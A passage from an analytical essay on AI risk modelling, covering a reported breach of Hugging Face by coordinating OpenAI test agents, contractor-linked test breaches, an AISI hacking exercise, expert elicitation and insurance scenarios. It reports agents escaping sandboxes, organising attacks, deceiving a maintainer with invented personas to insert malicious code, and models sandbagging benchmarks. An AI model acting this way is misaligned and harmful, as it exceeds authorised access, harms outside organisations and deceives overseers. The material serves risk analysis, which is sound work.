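An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up on the board. (Some of this may reflect time, because agents on hard tasks worked for longer, and OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning.)

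Training connected the earlier failures to the later ones. The agents that set up the July message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the store still offered a message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure increased during one of the model's training runs, in which such attempts sometimes earned a reward. Wiping the store on 6 July deleted the messages but did not undo the model's training, so an analyst who treated the rebuild as a fresh start would have underestimated the chance of a repeat.

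The 700 agents influenced one another's decisions to attack Hugging Face. Participation on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. Testing agents one at a time could not have measured this influence.

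OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of its public products cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Both claims are plausible, but the independent investigation did not cover the safeguards, and a monitor is likely to do well on the incident that prompted its expansion.

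### What an analyst could have composed beforehand

Suppose an analyst had tried to compose this event in early July 2026 from public records alone. The comparison that follows is an original exercise and not a finding of either investigation. At least five links in the chain had a public precedent:

- Models exploit flaws in the way people score them. OpenAI published an example in 2016.
- Agents break rules when their tasks are hard. METR covered this in its *Frontier Risk Report* of 19 May 2026, which documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.
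- An agent in a hacking test exploits the test's own infrastructure. OpenAI described a case in the system card for its o1 model in September 2024. The target had failed to start, so the agent could not do the task as intended.
- Working Hugging Face credentials sit exposed in public. The security firm Lasso found more than 1,600 of them in December 2023.
- A file that a user uploads can make Hugging Face's servers run hostile code. The security firm Wiz demonstrated this in April 2024.

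An analyst could have combined these failures into a fairly good scenario in which an agent with an impossible task breaks out of its sandbox through a service it is allowed to use, finds somebody's credentials, and uses an uploaded file to get into Hugging Face. The exact flaws in the package store were unknown at the time, but "some flaw in the store" would have been specific enough.

The new link was that the agents acted as a group. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and neither report cites an earlier public example of supposedly isolated agents finding each other and organising. Without this link, the scenario would have covered the start of the breach better than the rest, because one agent found both the credentials and the first way in, although it was searching in response to a request on the board. The scenario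 would have missed the spread of the attack to hundreds of agents, with coordinators and shared tools. Loss estimates based on this single-agent version would probably have been too low.

Even this partial success relies heavily on hindsight. The five precedents come from a search that started with the breach and worked backwards, a weakness of most of Woo's examples. There are more than two million ways to choose five records from a list of only 50, and nothing in the public record singled out this combination. The exercise therefore shows that the precedents were available, but not that anyone would have chosen these five in advance.

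People inside OpenAI had much better material. By the end of June, the message board, the route to the internet and the takeover of the package store had all occurred on the company's own systems. Exposed credentials had also been used there on 26 May to write to Hugging Face, in what OpenAI says was unrelated work. The report doesn't say when OpenAI discovered that use of the credentials. The only major step that had not yet happened was the attack on Hugging Face's own servers. An internal team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in May, and responders had seen the board again in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the board's significance when they rebuilt the store. Like Concorde's staff, the company had records of most of the steps but apparently never considered them together.

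Other developers also had relevant cases that outsiders could not yet use. Google's test breaches and some of Anthropic's happened before July but became public only afterwards. Slow disclosure probably hindered outside analysts that spring more than lack of imagination did.

### One contractor behind several entries

In August 2026 Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security weakness after Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, inadvertently gave the model internet access. The OECD monitor has two entries dated 6 August that could easily be mistaken for separate events but appear to describe this one breach. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions modifications to another company's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026)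 reports that no damage occurred.

Anthropic's models broke into three organisations between April and July. The OECD's monitor records all three breaches in one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated a month after Anthropic disclosed them. It records Meta's single breach in two entries, so an analyst counting entries would wrongly conclude that Meta had twice as many breaches as Anthropic.

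The Anthropic and Meta breaches very probably share a cause. Anthropic names Irregular as its evaluation partner, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary, *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, places all three breaches in a third party's test environment. Paganini (2026), in *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, reports that Irregular traced Meta's breach to what was apparently the same evaluation environment Anthropic had used.

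The evidence on Google is weaker. According to a press report that Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. This establishes that the cases shared a contractor, but not that the same misconfiguration caused them.

Together these cases involve three developers and seven breached organisations. If the breaches all came from one test setup, they would carry about as much information as two independent breaches, according to the clustering formula with a correlation of 0.5. This would matter to an insurer covering all three developers, because its risk would be less diversified than the number of developers suggests.

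The Hugging Face breach doesn't belong in this group. OpenAI (2026) has added dated updates to its first statement of 21 July, and Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later described other incidents, involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, as separate. Anyone who composed scenarios from the July news reports alone could have treated them all as one incident.

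An open internet connection does no harm unless a model also attacks something. Anthropic's review is unusual in reporting how many test runs it checked for this combination. It found six affected runs among 141,006 in which a model could have obtained internet access, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves once it is online, since in most of those runs the model presumably never got online.

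### Nineteen actions in ten runs

A test at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, comes closer to measuring that. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. That is about 1 run in 12, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. The models and tasks also differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to internet access. Still, an analyst who applied Anthropic's rate to agents with open access could be badly wrong.

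The worst sequence began when an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within about an hour.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. The other nine affected runs must therefore have been Mythos 5 runs, which gives the following shares:

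| What is counted | Affected | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 122 | 8% |
| Runs with Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| Runs with GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 3% |
| Runs with the other five models | 0 | 44 | 0% |
| Models | 2 | 7 | 29% |

This table excludes the 19 actions because there is no natural total to compare them with. One persistent agent can commit a dozen of them, and AISI stresses that the 19 were not separate incidents. Most came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. A database editor could reasonably record this test as 19 events, ten, two or one. The run is the right unit for estimating how often a run goes wrong, but even the ten runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate and accounts for others to reuse, and later agents found and used them.

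Those messages matter for the exercise on the Hugging Face breach because an analyst can now treat cooperation between separate agents as a recorded fault. Such cooperation had no public precedent in early July, but by the end of the month it had happened again, at another organisation and mostly with another company's model. The two cases also shared a likely trigger, since some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to believe they could not solve the task within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

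### Failures between working components

The breaches all occurred in tests of hacking ability, with safeguards off. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 reports of more ordinary failures in systems that combine several AI components, such as a program that finds documents and a language model that uses them to answer questions. Ninety-seven reports came from public records of 12 open-source projects, and 53 were anonymised reports from companies.

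To be included, an incident had to involve at least two interacting components, have a documented root cause, and either affect users or trigger a call to on-call staff. Paul and Nandy then sorted the incidents by where the failure began:

| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | The index of documents is out of date |
| Generation | 31 | The model invents an answer from irrelevant documents |
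| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holds up everything else |
| Orchestration | 28 | The system retries a failed step for ever |
| Integration | 24 | Two components use different data formats |

At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, but the system kept using the old model to process users' questions. Because the two models were incompatible, searches returned mostly irrelevant documents. The language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained. This is close to the accidents Leveson describes, in which no component fails.

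Paul and Nandy classed 51% of the incidents as silent, meaning the system passed all its health checks while giving wrong output. Staff took an average of 4.2 days to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Silent failures are more worrying for composition because a fault that lasts for days has far more time to overlap with a second fault than one fixed within the hour. In 34% of the incidents, a failure in one component grew as it passed through others.

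The percentages don't apply to AI systems in general. The inclusion rules admit only systems with interacting components, so the sample can't show what proportion of AI failures come from interaction. The rules also exclude near misses and undiscovered silent failures, so the true share of silent failures may be higher than 51%. Paul and Nandy report that retrieval failures multiplied later generation errors by 2.3, but they don't explain the calculation, and a collection of failures contains no uneventful requests for comparison. These gaps make the figure hard to use as a conditional probability in an event tree.

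At least one of their examples also needs checking. They describe a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programs, causing an exact equality test to fail and the system to silently drop 23% of its results. But the standard 64-bit floating-point format, which both programs' languages use by default, stores those two values identically, so the test would have passed. The recorded cause therefore can't be right as printed, though something may well have gone wrong between the programs.

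Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components and injected 23 kinds of fault, one for each type of failure in their catalogue. A fault reached 3.8 components on average without protection, and 0.4 with "circuit breakers", which cut off a component once it starts failing repeatedly. Each scenario injected a single fault, so the experiment measured how far one failure spreads. Testing what happens when two faults start independently would require injecting them in pairs. The 23 faults make 253 pairs, few enough to test them all.

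## Expert estimates and insurers' loss scenarios

A company can inject pairs of faults into its own test system, but nobody can stage a ransomware campaign against thousands of firms, or send a faulty update to every agent a developer supplies, as a test. Analysts who want probabilities for such events have to ask experts. The analysts usually break the scenario into steps, ask about each step separately, and combine the answers by computer.

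### From a scenario to an annual loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method of this kind in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each one into quantities that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose a measure of AI ability, in practice a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
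5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI system could solve harder and harder tasks on the benchmark.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

They developed the method on cyberattacks, for which

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four quantities by half, the loss rises about fivefold, to $101 million. Multiplying four moderate estimates can therefore produce a large total that none of the experts had in mind.

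Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 candidate scenarios. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), kept nine, ranging from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by nation-states. It favoured attacks that had often happened before and removed any that seemed unrealistic.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this favours familiar scenarios. They had heard from experts that AI might bring new combinations, such as an AI agent using AI worms to attack autonomous vehicles, but judged that these probably made up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human attacker directing them. None of the nine scenarios covered this kind of attack, though one breach doesn't show that such attacks account for much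 of the total risk.

### Asking the experts

Barrett and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the risk of ransomware attacks on small firms, and nine took part. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates. Typically, they estimated how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step if its AI system could solve a certain benchmark task and all easier ones. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their answers.

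The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither measures skill at deceiving people, although several of the scenarios depend on it. The experts had to guess what else a system that solves such puzzles could do.

The best guesses alone would give the wrong total. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the method uses a curve whose average is

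average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

If an expert's best guess is two attacks a year and the fitted curve runs from 1 to 15, the average is four, twice the best guess. If all four quantities in the loss equation were independent and each had an average twice its best guess, the expected loss would be 16 times the product of the best guesses.

The computer draws a value for each quantity, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. In each run it takes every value from the same expert, because an expert who overrates AI at one step probably does so at others. Mixing answers from different experts would let their errors cancel and make the result look more certain than it is.

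To save experts' time, Barrett and colleagues also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. Multiplying three quantities that are each 54% lower than the human ones is enough to produce a tenfold gap.

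The human experts' distribution also had a heavy tail. Its average was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the expected loss. Barrett and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against reading them as forecasts.

Agreement among experts can be misleading as well. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier exercise in which 16 of the 20 invited experts stayed for the whole workshop. They worked in two groups, which settled on different lines of reasoning and diverged. People who have just persuaded each other are no longer independent sources. If the groups were of equal size and the correlation within each was 0.5, the 16 experts would count as fewer than four independent ones under the clustering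 formula.

Murray and colleagues report that their language model's estimates closely matched those of one of the two groups, which is weak support because the groups disagreed. They also tested a human reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This is a sensible check for gross errors, but it involved one person and can't show that the other nine probabilities were accurate.

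### Steps that depend on one another

The method represents each scenario as a Bayesian network. An arrow runs from the benchmark score to each step of the attack, which builds in one common cause, because a more capable AI system may help with several steps at once. Barrett and colleagues also asked experts to estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one has.

They treat this as equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier steps. That is true if success at one step is possible only after success at every step before it, and if the experts keep this in mind. Otherwise, the answer can be too low. Suppose half of all firms are careless, and each step of an attack on them succeeds 90% of the time. The other half are careful, and each step succeeds only 10% of the time. The estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds depends on how much of the history the analyst uses:

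| What the analyst conditions on | Three steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the steps are independent) | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| The previous step only | 34% | 8% |
| All the earlier steps | 37% | 17% |

Each successful step is further evidence that the target firm is careless. An analyst who uses only the latest success discards most of that evidence, and discards more of it as the chain gets longer. Conditioning on only the previous step is still far better than assuming the steps are independent.

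Murray and colleagues admit other problems with how they handle dependence. They do not model the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals. They also assume that alternative routes to the same goal succeed or fail independently. They mention copulas as a remedy when the causes of dependence are unknown, but chose not to use them for simplicity.

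The most serious fault the scenarios share may be that their benchmark scores understate a model's abilities. This could happen because testers put too little effort into bringing those abilities out, or because the model deliberately does badly. Every scenario would then underestimate the risk, and Murray and colleagues expect the chance of this to outweigh every other input. Adding more scenarios would not help, because they would all use the same low scores.

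They also set the network's "leak" terms to zero. A leak term is the probability that something happens through a cause nobody has listed, so a value of zero assumes that every route has been listed. They say that this isn't the case and that they did it only to keep the model simple. This is an important limit for anyone hoping to discover unknown combinations, because the network can rank the routes that people have drawn but gives any others zero probability.

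The method also handles extreme losses poorly. The experts' ranges reflect their uncertainty about an average, but not how much individual attacks vary around it. Murray and colleagues accept that they have probably underestimated the total risk if losses have a heavy tail, and recommend modelling the tail separately.

### An estimate that starts with "if"

Some studies estimate only what would follow from a particular advance in AI. Halstead and Righetti (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. On that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

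Those are conditional estimates. To turn one into a forecast, someone also has to estimate how likely the advance is:

p(worm) = p(advance) × p(worm given the advance) + p(no advance) × p(worm given no advance)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a worm is 6% with the advance and 2% without it. If the advance is 25% likely, the overall forecast is 0.25 × 6% + 0.75 × 2%, or 3%. A headline that quoted the 6% would overstate the risk by a factor of two. The conditional figure is enough for Halstead and Righetti's argument that AI companies should test for this ability.

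### Events that nobody has imagined

All these estimates concern scenarios that somebody has already written down. *Dark Speculation*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors, also tries to account for those that nobody has. It divides possible catastrophes into events that have happened, events that people have imagined but not seen, and events that nobody has imagined. Writing a scenario moves an event from the third class to the second, so that underwriters (the people who assess risks for an insurer) can price it.

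The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. Catastrophes arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If N(t) is the number of events by time t and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are their losses, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If loss sizes don't depend on the number of events, the expected total loss is the event rate multiplied by the length of the period and the average loss. An event that costs $3 million and happens twice a year adds $6 million to the expected annual loss. So does one that costs $300 million and happens once in 50 years, although an insurer would need far more money in reserve for the second.

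Carpenter and his co-authors compare their estimator, which includes the imagined events, with one that uses only observed history. They conclude that theirs gives more complete and better calibrated estimates, under assumptions they consider reasonable about the cost of writing and assessing scenarios.

A short record often contains no example of a rare event, so an analyst who relied on history alone would estimate the event's rate as zero. But if an event that occurs once every 100 years on average happened once in a ten-year record, the analyst would estimate its rate as once every ten years, which is ten times too high.

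Adding imagined events to a loss estimate helps only if people can price them accurately enough. Suppose recorded types of event cost $6 million a year on average, and the types missing from the record actually cost another $10 million. An estimate based only on the record is $10 million too low. If underwriters price the missing events at $15 million, the total is $5 million too high, which is closer than the record alone. If they price them at $40 million, the total is $30 million too high, which is further off. The imagined events improve the estimate only if the underwriters' figure for them is less than twice the true cost of everything missing from the record. In the ransomware study, the human experts' and the language model's estimates differed by more than a factor of two.

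Someone who fears catastrophe more than wasted money might still prefer the high estimate. The scenarios may also be useful because they reveal weaknesses, even if their prices are inaccurate.

*Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the scenario writers independent of the underwriters. One good reason is that added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. The probability of a faulty update coinciding with a broken backup and a bank holiday can't exceed the probability of the faulty update alone, but the longer story is easier to picture. Underwriters need this detail to estimate the damage, but if they also wrote the story, they might overestimate its probability. The two groups can't be completely independent, however, because the proposal also requires each to revise its work in response to the other.

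An analyst who adds up the results may also count one event more than once. Three teams might describe the same cloud provider's failure differently, and adding their probabilities would count it three times, much as the early nuclear programme counted one accident at several stages of completion. Carpenter and his co-authors point out that probability theory requires distinct, describable events, and that AI risks often don't meet this requirement.

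The basic model also assumes that one event doesn't make the next more likely. The test breaches of 2026 fit this assumption poorly, because several of them involved the same contractor. The full model uses a Lévy process, a broader class that includes the compound Poisson process, but all Lévy processes still assume that separate periods are independent.

### How banks built scenarios

Banks have already tried this on a large scale. Under the Basel II agreement of 2004, a bank could use its own model to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses such as fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, required these models to draw on the bank's own losses, losses at other banks, expert scenarios, and information about the bank's business and controls.

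A bank with many small trading errors on record can compose a scenario for a much larger loss by combining those errors with another firm's disaster. For example, after a single trader cost Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, the bank's managers might ask which of their own controls would have stopped him, which might have failed, and how much they could have lost.

The model then had to estimate a loss so large that the bank would exceed it in only one year in 1,000. Banks generally needed just five years of their own data to do this. As with the 30 losses in the earlier example, several tails could fit such records equally well, so the estimate depended heavily on the curve and scenarios the bank chose. Regulators did set a cautious rule for dependence. A bank had to add up the capital for its different types of loss, as if severe losses of every type would occur together, unless it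 could justify a lower correlation.

In 2016 the Committee proposed withdrawing the modelled approach because the models had become too complex and banks with similar risks could get very different results. In 2017 it agreed on a standard formula as the replacement. Banks still use scenarios to look for weak controls, which doesn't require trusting a one-in-1,000-year figure.

### What an insurer's scenario specifies

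An insurer can put off estimating a disaster's probability by first estimating only what it would cost. *Dark Speculation* opens with an example from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asked insurers in 2024 to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive bomb in Atlanta. The right-hand column of the table below is an invented example of how the same kind of specification might look for AI.

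| Part of the specification | Atlanta bomb | Invented AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11:00 a.m. on Tuesday, 19 September 2023 | 9:00 a.m. on the first Monday of the month |
| Place | A named street corner, with coordinates | All customers of one named model provider |
| Cause | 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137 | An update that makes agents ignore limits on deleting files |
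| Spread | 200 metres, then about 10 km downwind | Every agent with permission to delete files, for six hours |
| Losses to report | Property, lost business, injured workers | Data recovery, lost business, claims by third parties |
| Simplifying assumption | Every worker in the zone has medical costs | Backups fail at one customer in five |

Lloyd's of London, a market in which many syndicates sell insurance, has long used Realistic Disaster Scenarios in this way. In the scenario for a Miami hurricane, for example, Lloyd's specifies the damaged area and the total insured loss, broken down by property type. Each syndicate applies the scenario to its own policies and reports its loss before and after reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. Lloyd's can add up these losses because every syndicate uses the same event. If each syndicate chose its own worst disaster, the total would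 be the loss from all those disasters happening in the same year.

An insurer can look up which of its policies cover buildings in Atlanta or Miami, but it would struggle to identify which are exposed to the invented AI scenario. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, their plan for an AI insurance market, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same model providers, cloud companies or tools. They want insurers to map these dependencies, and want each scenario to define the event, how losses spread, the probable maximum loss, and the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years.

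### Many claims from one cause

Such a map would show accumulation, the build-up of losses from one cause at a single insurer. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million is below 0.2%. If one tenth of each customer's risk instead comes from a shared model, as in the earlier example with β at 0.1, the expected payment is still $10 million. But in one year in 1,000, every customer claims at once and the insurer owes $1 billion, an amount that would grow if it sold more policies of the same kind.

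Trout and colleagues describe several ways AI losses could accumulate. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing services that agents run on. A popular application could pass one badly chosen setting to all its users. An outside event, such as a court ruling that makes AI companies liable for more kinds of harm, could cause losses across independent systems at once. Agents that belong to different firms could also set off a chain reaction, as trading programs have done in stock-market crashes. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people in the world study such chain reactions between agents full-time.

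They also mention that model providers run several families of models and that most application developers keep a second provider in reserve, both of which reduce the risk. This should help when a provider's service stops. It would help less if the second model made the same mistake as the first, which the experiments on shared errors suggest would sometimes happen.

Insurers currently limit accumulated losses by capping AI policies at tens of millions of dollars and excluding losses from widespread failures at model providers. The exclusions work only if an investigator can trace a loss to the provider, which requires logs that many customers may not keep.

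Much of insurers' AI risk comes from older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent coverage. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, such coverage made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. They also quote a view that many insurers don't know their exposure because they have no data and aren't asking the questions. If so, the 90% figure is unlikely to rest on good measurements and is best read as an informed guess.

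Trout and colleagues also see a warning in what they consider a significant disconnect between two surveys. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought that their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues may be right, but the surveys covered different questions and different firms. A company that uses AI only to draft letters could manage its risks adequately without any system for governing agents.

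### The $100 billion scenario

The best-known estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage would wipe out several trillion dollars of American economic output over five years. The estimate assumes that a disaster of this size occurs and that AI catastrophes would resemble large cyberattacks, for which published scenarios put the lost output of North America and Europe in the trillions. The proposed mechanism is that insurers rush to withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI, and investors pull out.

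The precedent for that mechanism is the attack of 11 September 2001, after which insurers stopped covering terrorism and major building projects halted. In 2026 dollars, Trout and colleagues put the direct loss of life at $14 billion, the direct loss of property at $42 billion, and the total including lost output at about $150 billion. That total is 2.7 times the direct losses. At the same ratio, an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct losses would cost about $270 billion in total. A total of even $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30.

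The trillions therefore depend mainly on the cyber scenarios and on the belief that AI has become unusually important to the economy. Trout and colleagues support the second point by noting that investment in AI accounted for much of recent American growth, and they call terrorism an imperfect comparison for this reason. But their figures for ordinary cyber losses are hard to reconcile. They put total losses in the tens of trillions of dollars, the share covered by insurance at between 1% and 10%, and worldwide premiums at $16 billion. Even 1% of $10 trillion is $100 billion, over six times the premiums. The figures may cover different periods, but readers can't safely rely on them.

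The $100 billion scenario also lacks most of what Trout and colleagues want from a scenario, including which systems fail, how the damage spreads and who pays. They leave the detailed work on catastrophes to future research. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* rightly describes the figure as a risk scenario and not a forecast. Insurers can't use it to set a price without a probability. The direct damage would average $1 billion a year if such a disaster happened once in 100 years, but $10 million a year if it happened once in 10,000 years.

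Some of the authors have a financial interest in how people respond to these numbers. Cristian Trout, the corresponding author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents. According to Fortune (2025), one of the company's leaders, Rune Kvist, predicted a $500 billion market for this kind of insurance. He is also a co-author, along with employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Insurers and brokers gain if businesses come to see AI cover as necessary. Developers could gain from the proposed government backstop, which would move part of the largest losses to taxpayers. (The report states that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim, and that their employers haven't endorsed it.)

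A sceptic can fairly say that insurers, who profit from selling protection, have described a frightening loss without showing how it would happen or how likely it is. That interest doesn't make their argument wrong. An insurer might sell more policies by exaggerating the danger, but it could go bankrupt if it underestimated it. Insurers also hold claims data and, unlike outside researchers, can require inspections.

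Trout and colleagues respond to concerns about the lack of data by citing nuclear power. Insurers in the 1970s reportedly estimated serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, far above the Reactor Safety Study's figure, and a later analysis found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. It is also close to the precursor programme's estimate for that decade. But if "serious" means damage to the reactor core, that rate clearly did not persist after 1980.
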